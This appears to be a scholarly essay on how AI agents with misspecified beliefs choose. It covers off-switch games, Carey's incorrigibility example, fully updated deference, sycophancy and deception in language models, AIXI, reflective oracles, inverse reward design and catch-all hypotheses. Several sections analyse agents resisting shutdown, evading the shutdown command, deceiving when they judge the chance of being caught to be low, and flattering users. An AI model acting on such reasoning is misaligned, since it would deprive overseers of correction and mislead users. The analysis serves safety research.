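If the assistant always asks, the user's best response is to allow the code only on version 2, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code. A robot can therefore ignore the switch without having a false model, but doing so is dangerous when its confidence is misplaced.

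### The off switch with a false model

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left misspecification to future work, and Carey (2017) took it up in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general setting in which a machine tries to maximize a person's reward without knowing what that reward is. In Carey's example, the human is equally likely to be either of two types. A risky action is worth 2 to one type and −50 to the other, and a safe action is worth 1 to both. The robot learns the human's type from the orders it gets.

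There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error. A robot with the error believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, when the true values are 2 and −50. The robot is uncertain about the reward, as the designers intended, but the risky action is best under every hypothesis it has, so no order can change its choice. There is a one in twenty chance that the robot has the error and the human is of the type that suffers. The loss of 50 in that case lowers the game's expected value by 2.5, so no strategy for the human can make the expected value positive.

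Adding an off switch does not help. The faulty robot values shutdown at 0 and the risky action at 2 or more, so it ignores the shutdown command. Carey points out that the earlier theorems don't apply, since they assume that the robot has the right posterior. This robot's posterior is wrong and will not converge on the truth.

Carey then requires the robot to always shut down when told to. The human orders the safe action, which yields 1 if the robot is sound, and shuts the robot down if it disobeys. This restores a positive expected value of 0.9. However, if the faulty robot can find a route on which the human can't give the shutdown command, it will take that route, and the expected value is negative again.

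Changing the reward for shutdown doesn't reliably fix this. If the designers offer a large reward for shutting down, the sound robots also shut down and do no useful work. If they give the robot a reward equal to what it expected from continuing, the result depends on whether avoiding the switch slightly lowers or raises its reward. Carey thinks a small gain is just as realistic as a small loss, since the robot might find another use for the switch's parts.

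Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module whose code engineers can verify, and that even a robot with a wrong prior and reward function should have no incentive to remove it. This is a sensible aim, but the failed patches show that much work remains. The sign error is also an easy case in one respect, because a programmer could name it and look for it.

### When the agent has finished learning

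Another objection to relying on uncertainty is that an agent can learn enough to lose its uncertainty. Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Suppose an agent thinks that one of three reward functions is right, each with probability 1/3. It can achieve a reward of 10 if it optimizes the right one and 0 if it optimizes either of the others. If it shuts down, people who know which one is right will achieve a reward of 6. Guessing has an expected reward of about 3.3, so the agent will shut down if those are its only options.

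But the agent may do better by staying on, watching people until it has learned which function is right, and then acting for itself. If the delay reduces the value of acting by 1, to 9, the agent resists shutdown. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer, and an agent that foresees this has a reason to resist from the start. Preventing it from learning from people doesn't help either, because it deferred only on the assumption that their behaviour reflects the right function.

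Defenders of reward uncertainty reply that the agent may not be making a mistake. If the true reward is among the three functions, the agent is right to stay on, because people end up with 9 instead of 6. Its resistance does harm only if it assigned the true reward zero prior probability. On this view, the problem of fully updated deference is mostly misspecification, together with the competitive disadvantage of building agents whose beliefs stay well calibrated.

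*Human Control* (2023) gives formal support to part of this reply. It proves that an agent of this kind never stays on when an attentive human would ask it to shut down, provided four conditions hold. The agent must have correctly inferred the hidden variable in the model, be able to control its own shutdown, and know what the human has observed apart from that variable, and the human must not ask for shutdown needlessly. An agent that is certain can therefore still obey if its belief is true.

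The critics can accept all of this. They want an off switch because they doubt that anyone can write down a prior that leads to the true reward. If someone could, a switch would be much less necessary. If the prior is wrong, the agent treats a person's attempt to switch it off as one more observation, interprets it using the same false hypotheses, and may conclude that the person is confused. Reward uncertainty can still be useful while the agent has a lot left to learn, and some supporters defend it as a stopgap. But it can't serve as a fallback for a bad prior, because the prior determines how the agent interprets correction.

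### Data that depend on the agent's choices

The agent's beliefs did not affect how the coin landed. Often, though, an agent's beliefs affect its actions, which in turn affect the evidence it gets. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies a theory of this feedback by the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo to language models. An action is a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if it looks best under whichever of the agent's hypotheses is closest to the data that the action produces. Both the belief and the action can then persist, even if the belief is false.

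Their main example is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. The model can agree with the user or correct the user. Agreeing wins approval with probability p_S, and correcting wins it with probability p_H. The model treats agreement and honesty as opposite ends of a single scale, so in each of its hypotheses agreeing wins approval with probability θ and correcting with probability 1 − θ. If it agrees a share s of the time, the nearest hypothesis is

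θ = s × p_S + (1 − s) × (1 − p_H)

Suppose agreeing wins approval 60% of the time and correcting wins it 80%. A model that always agrees gets 60% approval and infers that correcting would get only 40%, so it keeps agreeing. A model that always corrects gets 80% and infers that agreeing would get only 20%, so it keeps correcting. Both habits are stable, even though correcting is better. If the rates are instead 30% for agreeing and 40% for correcting, neither habit is stable. Whichever one the model tries looks worse than the other, so it switches back and forth.

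Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behaviour that can persist if and only if p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below it. If the model had the right hypotheses, p_H would only need to exceed p_S. The exact threshold of 0.5 comes from the assumption that the two probabilities sum to one, so it should not be taken as a target for real training.

They also study deception, where the model may underestimate its chance of being caught. In their numbers, honesty pays 10, successful deception pays 100, and getting caught costs 100, so deception is worth trying only if the chance of being caught is below 0.45. Suppose the true chance is higher than that. The outcome then depends on the range of chances that the model can conceive of:

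- If the whole range is below 0.45, the model goes on deceiving however often it is caught, because it moves only to the top of its range.
- If the whole range is above 0.45, it stays honest.
- If the range includes values on both sides, honesty is stable but fragile. A model that never deceives gets no evidence about the risk, so nothing rules out an optimistic belief that would lead it to try.

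The last case can occur even when the model is correct. The true chance may lie within the range and remain unknown only because the experiment is never run.

The paper tests both theorems on six language models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. In the sycophancy test, users stated false beliefs, such as that the earth is flat. The models chose whether to agree with the user or correct them, and each choice won approval at random, at a rate the experimenters set. Each run had 50 steps, and the model could see its last 10 results. When correcting won approval more than half the time and agreeing did not, the models were almost always honest, and in the reverse case they were almost always sycophantic. When both rates were high, results varied widely from run to run. When both were low, the models switched between agreeing and correcting most often, as the theorem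 predicts.

These patterns fit the theory, but they also fit a simpler one. A model with no hypothesis about agreement and honesty could repeat whatever has mostly won approval and switch after mostly failing. It would then get stuck when both rates are high and switch back and forth when both are low. The results therefore don't show that the models hold the particular false belief in the theorem.

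The deception test is less informative because the experimenters supplied the models' beliefs, so it can't show that training produces them. They used the system prompt, which gives a model its standing instructions, to make it overconfident, pessimistic or conflicted about the risk of being caught. Overconfident models deceived nearly every time, even as the chance of being caught approached certainty. Pessimistic models almost never did, even when the chance was zero. Conflicted models deceived less as the risk rose but often continued after it passed 0.45. Strikingly, repeated failure did not overcome the prompt.

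Xu and colleagues recommend designing a model's hypothesis space to exclude beliefs that would justify unsafe behaviour. For example, a separate component could estimate the risk of failure but never report a figure below some minimum. This would deliberately break Cromwell's rule by giving zero probability to the hypothesis that deception is safe, so that no evidence could raise that probability. This could work against dangerous beliefs the designers have identified, but they can't exclude ones they haven't thought of.

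## First answer: a hypothesis space broad enough to contain the truth

An agent can avoid leaving out the truth by considering every hypothesis a computer program can express. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives some weight to each of these hypotheses, including those whose programs use chance. If some program could simulate the world, however slowly, this space contains the truth. The agent can then be wrong only about how much weight to give the truth, and it will correct that error with experience. On this view, an agent that optimizes less hard gives up reward and gains nothing.

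### Every computable world

Solomonoff's prior favours simple hypotheses. If K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes hypothesis h, the weight of h is

w(h) = 2^(−K(h))

A hypothesis that takes 10 bits to write down gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits gets about one in a million. Because no valid program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most one. The prior follows Cromwell's rule by giving every computable hypothesis a nonzero weight, including those that nobody has thought of.

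The agent predicts with the weighted average of all the hypotheses, M. If μ is the true hypothesis, it contributes its own share to this average, so for any sequence of observations x

M(x) ≥ w(μ) × μ(x)

Rearranging this and taking logarithms gives

log₂ [μ(x) / M(x)] ≤ K(μ)

The left side is the agent's total loss, the extra surprise it accumulates over the whole sequence because it did not know the truth. The right side does not depend on the length of the sequence.

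Suppose the shortest program for the true world has 1,000 bits, about the length of a 125-character sentence. Its prior weight is around 10⁻³⁰¹, yet the agent's total loss never exceeds 1,000 bits. Over a million observations, the loss averages at most 0.001 bits per observation. If the world is deterministic, the agent loses at least one bit whenever it gives the actual outcome a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times.

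The agent that watched a coin land heads 70% of the time lost about 0.22 bits per toss once it had settled on a 90% chance of heads. That is about 220 bits over 1,000 tosses, and the losses never stopped. If we add a third hypothesis, a 70% chance of heads, with a prior of only 1 in 1,000, the agent's total loss can't exceed log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, however long the tossing goes on. At the average rate of learning, the new hypothesis overtakes the 90% one after about 40 tosses, and the agent then refuses to pay 0.80 for a ticket worth 0.70.

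The same inequality gives some protection even if no program describes the world exactly. It holds for every program in the space, so the agent's total loss exceeds any program's loss by at most that program's length.

Solomonoff's mixture only makes predictions. In 2000 Marcus Hutter turned it into an agent called AIXI, whose hypotheses are programs that respond to its actions with observations and rewards. Let V(π, h) be the total reward that a policy π can expect in world h, with later rewards counting for less. AIXI follows the policy that maximizes

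Σ w(h) × V(π, h)

and updates the weights as it learns. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that Bayesian predictions of this kind converge on the truth even if the world keeps changing, for example because other agents in it are learning. The reward the agent expects from its own policy also converges on what the policy actually earns. An agent like this could not go on buying overpriced tickets forever.

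### The cost of a single mistake

The bound limits how often the agent is badly surprised, but one surprise can be very harmful. In the example of the thousand plans, some program describes a world in which plan 1000 causes a harm of 20, so the agent's hypothesis space includes this possibility. But a program of almost the same length describes a world in which plan 1000 brings a bonus of 20, and the other 999 plans provide no evidence about which is true. If the agent gives each possibility a probability of 1 in 1,000, they cancel out in its expected reward, so it still chooses plan 1000 and gets −19. The prior doesn't guarantee that the agent will consider the harm more likely than the bonus.

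A defender can reply that a real agent would have more experience to draw on. If it had seen many proxies fail at the top of their range, it could learn this pattern, which is as computable as any other. That is a fair reply, but it assumes the agent has already encountered such failures and survived them.

### Players who try to predict one another

An agent whose hypothesis space is all computable worlds has no hypothesis for a world that contains another agent like it. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose a program could learn to predict every computable opponent. Somebody could then write an opponent that runs this program on the game so far and shows whichever side the program assigns the lower probability. This opponent is computable, but the program never learns to predict it. So an agent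 that learns to predict every computable opponent must be incomputable, which puts it outside its own hypothesis space. If two such agents met, both would have misspecified models.

The same difficulty arises in game theory. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, see one another's moves and choose the best reply to their beliefs. They proved that the players learn to predict one another if each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Their play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

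*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the condition with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy on a list cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is also on the list, so players who consider only these strategies have a grain of truth. If tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the best reply is no longer always on the list, because a player whose opponent may be playing tit for tat can gain by defecting and later going back to cooperating.

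Adding the missing reply doesn't solve the problem because, as Meulemans and colleagues explain, once one player considers the new strategy, that player's own best reply changes. The other player must then add this new reply, which changes the other player's best reply too. The space therefore has to be a fixed point, meaning that it must already contain the best replies to itself.

John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 how hard this is. In many repeated games, including matching pennies, no set of strategies can meet four conditions at once. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, list them:

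- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the others.
- **Caution and symmetry:** simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the actions, produce another strategy in the set.
- **Purity:** for every strategy that randomizes, the set has a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomizing strategy takes with more than some minimum probability.
- **Consistency:** each player always has a nearly best reply in the set.

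Matching pennies shows where the conflict comes from. A deterministic player loses every round once its opponent has learned to predict it, so it can't be playing its best reply.

### How a reflective oracle closes the loop

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's solution lets agents consult a *reflective oracle*. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not settle by itself. Given a program T, an input x and a probability p, a reflective oracle answers whether T outputs 1 on x with probability above p. T may also consult the oracle, so the oracle has to answer questions about programs whose behaviour depends on its answers.

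This can lead to a version of the liar paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. The program is certain to output 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no, so both answers are false. The paradox is avoided if the oracle can answer at random when the true probability is exactly the threshold p, which is one half here. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and there is no contradiction.

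Some programs run forever without producing an output. The oracle assigns their missing probability to one output or the other, and does so consistently, so every program ends up with a complete probability distribution. An agent can find any of these probabilities by repeated halving. It asks the oracle whether the probability is above 1/2, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions narrow the probability to a range of about 0.001.

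A program that uses the oracle can also compute predictions that weigh up all the programs that use the oracle. The agent's hypothesis space therefore includes its own way of predicting.

Its way of choosing is in the space too. Suppose actions a and b have values V(a) and V(b) between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(a) − V(b) + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is above one half. If a is worth 0.7 and b is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes a. If the two are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which costs the agent nothing. This is how two agents that only ever maximize expected reward can end up randomizing between heads and tails in matching pennies.

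Nachbar's result does not rule this out, because the space fails the purity condition. It contains strategies that randomize in ways no deterministic strategy in the space can follow.

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. But Leike and colleagues prove that at least one such oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that settle on the right answers, although no one can tell at any stage how close the guesses are.

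The 2016 paper stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to its space, but it did not prove this or construct the set of strategies explicitly. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, do both. They show that Bayesian players who know which computable game they are repeating will come close to a Nash equilibrium without knowing each other's strategies or assuming that the others are rational. They also extend reflective oracles from two options to any finite number.

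*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses hypotheses that describe whole universes, including the agent, whereas AIXI's describe only the environment. The agent therefore predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Meulemans and colleagues prove that some hypothesis spaces contain every computable universe and also the universes in which such agents interact. They build one with a reflective oracle and another with a new oracle that answers questions about the agents' own mixture of hypotheses. The new oracle does not have to assign outputs to programs that run forever, but it requires all the agents to share a prior and to plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

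In both versions, the agents' predictions converge on the truth, and each agent eventually acts almost optimally given its own beliefs. An agent may treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. Two copies of the same agent can therefore cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would defect under standard game theory.

### Beliefs that experience never tests

An agent with a grain of truth can still do badly if it doesn't know what game it is in. Leike and colleagues describe a game of matching pennies in which the first player, who wins when the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads. The first player wins two rounds in three, but could win every round by always showing heads. The second wins one round in three, but could win every round by showing the opposite of the first player's pattern.

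Suppose each player assigns a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that any change of habit leads to a reward of 0 forever. The expected reward from a change is then at most 0.1 a round, which is less than either player earns now. Neither ever changes, so neither finds out that the belief is false. Both correctly predict what they see. They are stuck in a similar way to the language model that always agreed with users, even though their hypothesis space, unlike the model's, includes the truth.

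Solomonoff's prior can resemble this seemingly perverse one, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and some languages make a dogmatic hypothesis very short. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for some choice of language, an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead fails to converge on the policy that is best by its own beliefs, even though its hypothesis space contains the truth.

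*Thompson sampling* avoids this trap. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that such agents converge on nearly best replies even in unknown games. But random exploration can also lead an agent to do something it can't recover from. Meulemans and colleagues note that this is compatible with the guarantee, because every policy counts as optimal once the agent can no longer affect the world. The guarantee therefore doesn't ensure that an agent will avoid disasters.

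### Treating the proxy as evidence

An agent with a proxy reward also needs hypotheses about the true reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposed learning about the true reward from the proxy. Designers write a proxy with certain training environments in mind and keep it if the agent behaves well there. The proxy is therefore good evidence of what they want in those environments but weak evidence of what they want elsewhere.

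The method describes a reward function by a list of weights w, one for each feature of the world that the agent can register. By Bayes' rule,

P(w | proxy) is proportional to P(proxy | w) × P(w)

P(proxy | w) is high if the proxy produces behaviour in training that scores well under w. The candidates for the true reward can include rewards that the designer couldn't have written down. But *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the agent needs a prior over them.

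The 2017 paper tested the method on terrain that was absent from training. In a simple example, a robot trains on maps of dirt and grass, with a proxy reward that subtracts 1 for each square of dirt and 2 for each square of grass. Nobody thought of lava, so the proxy subtracts nothing for it. In a new place, the robot can reach its target over 10 squares of dirt, or over 4 squares of dirt and 2 of lava. The proxy scores these routes at −10 and −4, so a robot that maximizes the proxy crosses the lava.

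Inverse reward design accounts for the absence of lava in training. The designers would have been equally likely to write this proxy whether each square of lava was worth +10 or −10, so the robot's posterior for lava is the same as its prior. Suppose the robot thinks these two values are equally likely and is sure of the values for dirt and grass. Then the lava route is worth either 16 or −24.

The average of these is still −4, which is better than −10, so a robot that only maximized expected reward would cross the lava. It stays on the dirt because the method adds a rule to avoid states whose reward is very uncertain. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the method reduced reward hacking in the experiments and made the agent risk-averse in unfamiliar situations. This doesn't show that a broad set of candidate rewards makes maximization safe, because the caution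 came partly from the planning rule. A prior that assigned low expected reward to unknown terrain could also have kept the robot off the lava without the extra rule, but somebody would have had to supply that prior.

The robot can be unsure about lava only if its features distinguish lava from everything else. Suppose its sensors register lava as dirt. The lava route then looks like 6 squares of dirt, which is better than 10 under every reward function that penalizes dirt. The robot is wrongly certain that the lava route is better, just as it would have been without the method. *Inverse Reward Design* also covers cases with many features, where the system can detect that a situation is unlike training. This helps because nobody has to name the new terrain in advance, but the terrain must still differ from the old in some way that the robot measures.

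Later methods collect more evidence about the reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment and combines them into one estimate of the true reward. The designer has a chance to notice lava if it appears in any of those environments, but otherwise the combined estimate is no more informative about lava than a single proxy. The survey also describes systems that ask the user about states whose reward is uncertain. Only the robot with lava in its features could ask about it, because the other robot mistakes lava for dirt and has no reason to ask.

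### Incomputable agents and unobserved rewards

No computer can run AIXI or the oracle-based agents. Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations, such as neural networks, to lose the grain of truth, and they leave open whether performance would then decline gradually. The results about agents predicting one another also require every agent to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it may be more reasonable for people who share a culture. Developers who borrow these ideas would therefore still have a limited hypothesis space that may omit the truth, a case the convergence theorems don't cover.

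In AIXI and the agents built on it, the reward is part of what the agent observes. If that reward is a proxy, the agent learns to predict the proxy and maximizes it, even with unlimited computing power.

Designers could instead give the agent hypotheses about a true reward that it never observes. Suppose two hypotheses describe the same world h, including everything people say and do, but disagree about whether the true reward is r₁ or r₂. Every observation e is equally likely under both, so

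P(h, r₁ | e) / P(h, r₂ | e) = P(h, r₁) / P(h, r₂)

and no amount of evidence changes the odds between them. The agent that runs an energy grid could predict every outage, sensor reading and complaint, and still not know whether its designers would accept looser safety limits in exchange for fewer outages.

To learn that from the complaints, the agent needs an assumption about how people's words and actions depend on what they want. Inverse reward design makes such an assumption about how designers choose proxies. If the assumption is wrong, more data can make the agent more confident in the wrong reward. A set of candidates as large as Armstrong proposes might well include the right reward, but the agent would still need a sound way to identify it.

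## Second answer: probability reserved for what has not been thought of

An agent whose list of hypotheses may be incomplete can reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "something I have not thought of". But to learn and choose by the usual rules, the agent also needs to know how likely each piece of evidence would be, and how good or bad each action would be, if the catch-all were true.

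### What "something else" predicts

Statisticians argued about this in a discussion published in 1962 and reproduced in *The “catch-all” factor* (Barnard, 2015). George Barnard objected that the probabilities of hypotheses add up to one only if the list is complete, and that nobody can list every hypothesis. Savage replied that anyone can complete a list by adding "something else". He admitted that the probability of a given observation under "something else" is vague, but thought "something else" was itself usually very improbable.

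Savage's example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. The possible temperatures seem to cover every answer, but californium might turn straight into gas or soften gradually like glass, and so have no definite melting point. An experimenter can still calculate how probable each melting point is, assuming there is one, without using the catch-all.

Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else". Lindley answered that all probabilities are conditional on the hypotheses people have suggested so far, and used ε for the probability of the hypotheses no one has suggested. Mathematicians usually use ε for very small quantities, but Barnard pointed out that this one could be anything up to 1. "Choice of letter has an emotional significance," he added. Another participant suggested making conditional bets, which are off if the condition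 turns out to be false. A bookmaker can cancel a bet, but the conservationist can't undo the release of the moth after discovering that she left out a possibility.

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) gives an example that shows how much depends on Barnard's question. A food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five test positive. The probability of this is 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 for a careless one, so the odds on a careless kitchen rise by a factor of 3.2 million. But the result was improbable under both hypotheses, and it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated.

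Suppose she had reserved 1% for a catch-all and split the rest equally between the two kitchens. If the catch-all gives five positive tests a probability of x, its own probability afterwards is

0.01 × x / (0.01 × x + 0.99 × 0.00016)

This is 98% if x = 1, 66% if x = 1/32 (the chance of five heads in five flips of a fair coin), and 0.06% if x = 0.00001. The words "something else" give her no reason to choose one value of x over another.

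The philosopher Abner Shimony, who took up the catch-all in 1970, suggested giving it no number. Wenmackers and Romeijn agree. They either carry the unknown quantities through the calculation as symbols or leave the catch-all out and treat every probability as conditional on the named hypotheses. The odds between two named hypotheses are the same either way, because the unknown quantities cancel. A scientist can therefore compare two theories without knowing those quantities, but an agent's decision about whether to hold back depends on them.

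In 1992 the philosopher John Earman described how new theories could be "shaved off" the catch-all, each taking its initial probability from the reserve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives a similar example, in which doctors who learn of a new disease turn part of their old catch-all about the cause of a patient's symptoms into an explicit hypothesis. Earman was not satisfied with this account, because later theories would have to start with smaller and smaller probabilities, and he doubted that it described scientific revolutions well. The third answer covers the separate problem of how an agent should revise its beliefs after a discovery.

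### Every other way the world might be

Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two kinds of catch-all. An *objective* catch-all covers every possibility inconsistent with those the agent has in mind. They doubt that an agent could make sense of this, because she would have to subtract her own possibilities from a universal set, some of whose members she can't articulate. A *subjective* catch-all covers only the possibilities that she suspects she has left out but can't specify. They think reasoning with a subjective catch-all is much like ordinary reasoning. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work, for example, may allow for "some unusual road incident" without thinking of collisions or swooping magpies.

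They also don't think that every agent has a catch-all. A tenant who considers only whether her rent will go up, and never suspects that she has missed anything, has reserved no probability for the landlord selling the flat, so a model that gave her a catch-all would misdescribe her reasoning.

De Canson defends the objective catch-all in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024). Her example is a person who has received a wrapped book and has never heard of short stories. He considers that it may be a novel or a collection of poems. Standard Bayesian theory requires anyone who considers a proposition to consider its negation too, so he must also consider that the book is neither. He can do this without a list of the other genres, just as anyone can consider that it might not rain without a list of the kinds of dry weather.

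Critics object that there is no principled way to give such a proposition a probability, and the philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote of its "utter intractability". De Canson replies that we can know something about a proposition without knowing what it contains. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think that the book is neither a novel nor poetry. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed can reasonably expect today's theories to be replaced by something nobody has thought of yet. Named hypotheses can be just as obscure. A layperson told that the two candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity may understand them no better than "other".

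De Canson is right that evidence can bear on the probability of a catch-all. But her examples are about belief, and a decision also depends on value. The recipient may be nearly sure that the book is none of the ones he has considered and still not know whether he will enjoy it.

### Rejecting an option that is best in every case described

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. Nobody has tried it on the scale needed to counter climate change, and its side effects are mostly unknown. Steele and Stefánsson describe a policy-maker who prefers geoengineering in every case she can describe but still decides against it, because she suspects there are cases she can't describe.

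They set this out in a table of symbols. Here is a version with illustrative numbers:

| | Cooling, no serious side effects | Cooling with severe smog | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Geoengineering | 10 | 3 | −100 |
| No geoengineering | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected utility of geoengineering is 6 + 0.9 − 10 = −3.1, so she does better by abstaining. She is maximizing expected utility, even though an observer who saw only the two described cases would think she was passing up the best option.

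A catch-all can also count in favour of an option. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, part of the appeal of a film festival is the chance of discovering a genre you didn't know existed.

They suggest working backwards from a choice to what the policy-maker must think of the unknown. If she gives the catch-all a probability of 0.1 and abstains, she must value geoengineering in that case below −69. If she gives it a probability of 0.01 and divides the rest between the described cases in the same proportions, she must value it below about −760. We can't tell from her refusal which of these she believes, or whether she has good reason for either. We can justify any choice with some combination of probability and value, so a catch-all can guide a decision only if something other than the choice itself supports the numbers.

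The same method sometimes works within a single case. The policy-maker may be able to describe one way severe smog could occur, with everything else unchanged, while suspecting that there are others. If she says what she would prefer given severe smog of any kind, and what she would prefer given the kind she can describe, we can infer from the difference how bad she expects the other kinds to be. This doesn't work if she suspects that every case contains some further distinction she hasn't thought of, but can't fully describe any part of any case.

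### A utility for the unknown

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, put the catch-all in the list of consequences instead of the list of states. They add a consequence x, meaning "none of the above", with its own utility, which is high for people who are excited by the unknown and low for people who are frightened by it.

One of their examples involves two medicines for the same condition: one that has been in use for some time, and a newly approved one that did better in tests. Each may lead to success, failure or x, an unforeseen side effect that may take years to appear. That gives 3 × 3 = 9 states, five of which include x.

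Suppose success is worth 1, failure 0 and x −2. Without unforeseen effects, the old medicine succeeds 70% of the time and the new one 80%. If the patient thinks an unforeseen effect has a 1% chance with the old medicine and a 10% chance with the new one, the expected utilities are

old: 0.99 × 0.7 − 0.01 × 2 ≈ 0.67

new: 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.52

and she takes the old one. If she thinks that the chance is 10% for both, the old medicine is worth only 0.43 and she takes the new one.

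Karni and Vierø want to infer the utility of x from choices, so they allow only bets that someone could settle. A promise to deliver x makes no sense in a state where the medicines lead only to success and failure, but in the five states where something new turns up, a person can promise to deliver whatever it is. The utility inferred from these bets represents the patient's attitude to the unknown, which may not be well founded. Experience can raise the probability of further surprises as well as lower it, which avoids Earman's worry that the reserve can only shrink. Explorers who found unsuspected regions of the Earth left fewer to find, whereas the discovery of atoms and of the structure of DNA gave scientists reason to think they knew less than they had supposed.

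Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, apply the idea to agents that learn what causes what by acting. Their agent knows that some observation may force it to abandon its current view of the world, but can't say what that observation would be. It gives such a surprise a value v\* and gives each action a its own probability of surprise, ξ(a). If V(a) is what the agent expects from the action when there is no surprise, the action's overall value is

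ξ(a) × v\* + (1 − ξ(a)) × V(a)

They tell the story of a governor in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. People began to breed cobras for the money, many escaped, and the number of wild cobras rose. In their example, the governor expects a value of −1 with a bounty and −2 without, but the bounty brings −5. Suppose he looks only one period ahead, values a surprise at −5 and expects no surprise if he offers no bounty. Offering the bounty is then worth −1 − 4ξ, where ξ is the chance that it leads to a surprise. He should therefore drop the idea if he thinks this chance is above one in four, even if it has never occurred to him that people might breed cobras.

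A high value for surprise can lead an agent to experiment. The paper also describes a hypothetical tribe that performs a ritual every morning because it believes the sun won't rise otherwise, so it never finds out that it is wrong. The tribe expects a value of 9 from a day with the ritual and 0 from a day without it. If it looks only one day ahead, and sees a 10% chance of surprise in skipping the ritual and none in performing it, it would have to value a surprise above 90 to skip the ritual. Halpern and colleagues note that their agent is drawn to the unknown only when the options it understands are poor.

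### When the catch-all cancels out

The governor would offer the bounty after all if he thought that a surprise was equally likely either way. If every action has the same probability of surprise, c, and a surprise has the same value whichever action leads to it, the difference between any two actions a and b is

(1 − c) × (V(a) − V(b))

This is smaller than before but has the same sign, so the ranking doesn't change. An agent can therefore reserve a great deal of probability for the unforeseen and still make the same choice it would have made otherwise.

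In the example of the thousand plans, the agent doesn't know that plan 1000 causes a harm of 20. Suppose it suspects that any plan might do some harm of that size, and gives each a 5% chance. This subtracts 0.05 × 20 = 1 from the expected reward of every plan. Plan 1000 is now worth 0, plan 999 is worth −0.001 and plan 1 is worth −0.999. The agent still chooses plan 1000 and gets −19. (It would behave differently if it could do nothing at all for a sure reward of 0 and gave the plans more than a 5% chance of harm. The catch-all would then fall on the plans and not on doing nothing.)

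Now suppose that people have tried plans 1 to 990 but not plans 991 to 1000. If the agent assigns the 5% chance of harm only to the untried plans, plan 1000 is still worth 0, but plan 990 is worth 0.99. The agent chooses plan 990 and gets 0.99.

The exact 5% figure hardly matters, because plan 1000 scores only 0.01 more than plan 990, so any chance of harm above 0.01/20, or 1 in 2,000, is enough to change the choice. An agent may therefore need only a rough idea of how likely a surprise is, provided it knows which options are most exposed to one and the harm is in fact among those options.

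### Where the weights come from

Anyone who makes the catch-all probability larger in some cases than in others needs a reason for the difference. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that people should expect the unforeseen when they do something unprecedented or face a very complex decision, and that they can learn from experience which situations these are. Their main example is new technology. When scientists first sent information between house-sized computers in the late 1960s, few people imagined that everyone would one day carry a computer in their pocket.

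A track record can be used to estimate the probability and size of unlisted harm. Suppose a conservation agency has released imported insects 40 times, and 4 of the releases did harm that nobody had listed beforehand. The agency can then give the next release about a 10% chance of unlisted harm and use the average loss from those 4 releases as the size of that harm, without having any idea what might go wrong. It still has to decide which past releases are similar enough to count. This is harder for unusual plans, which have fewer similar precedents and are also the plans for which an agent most needs a record.

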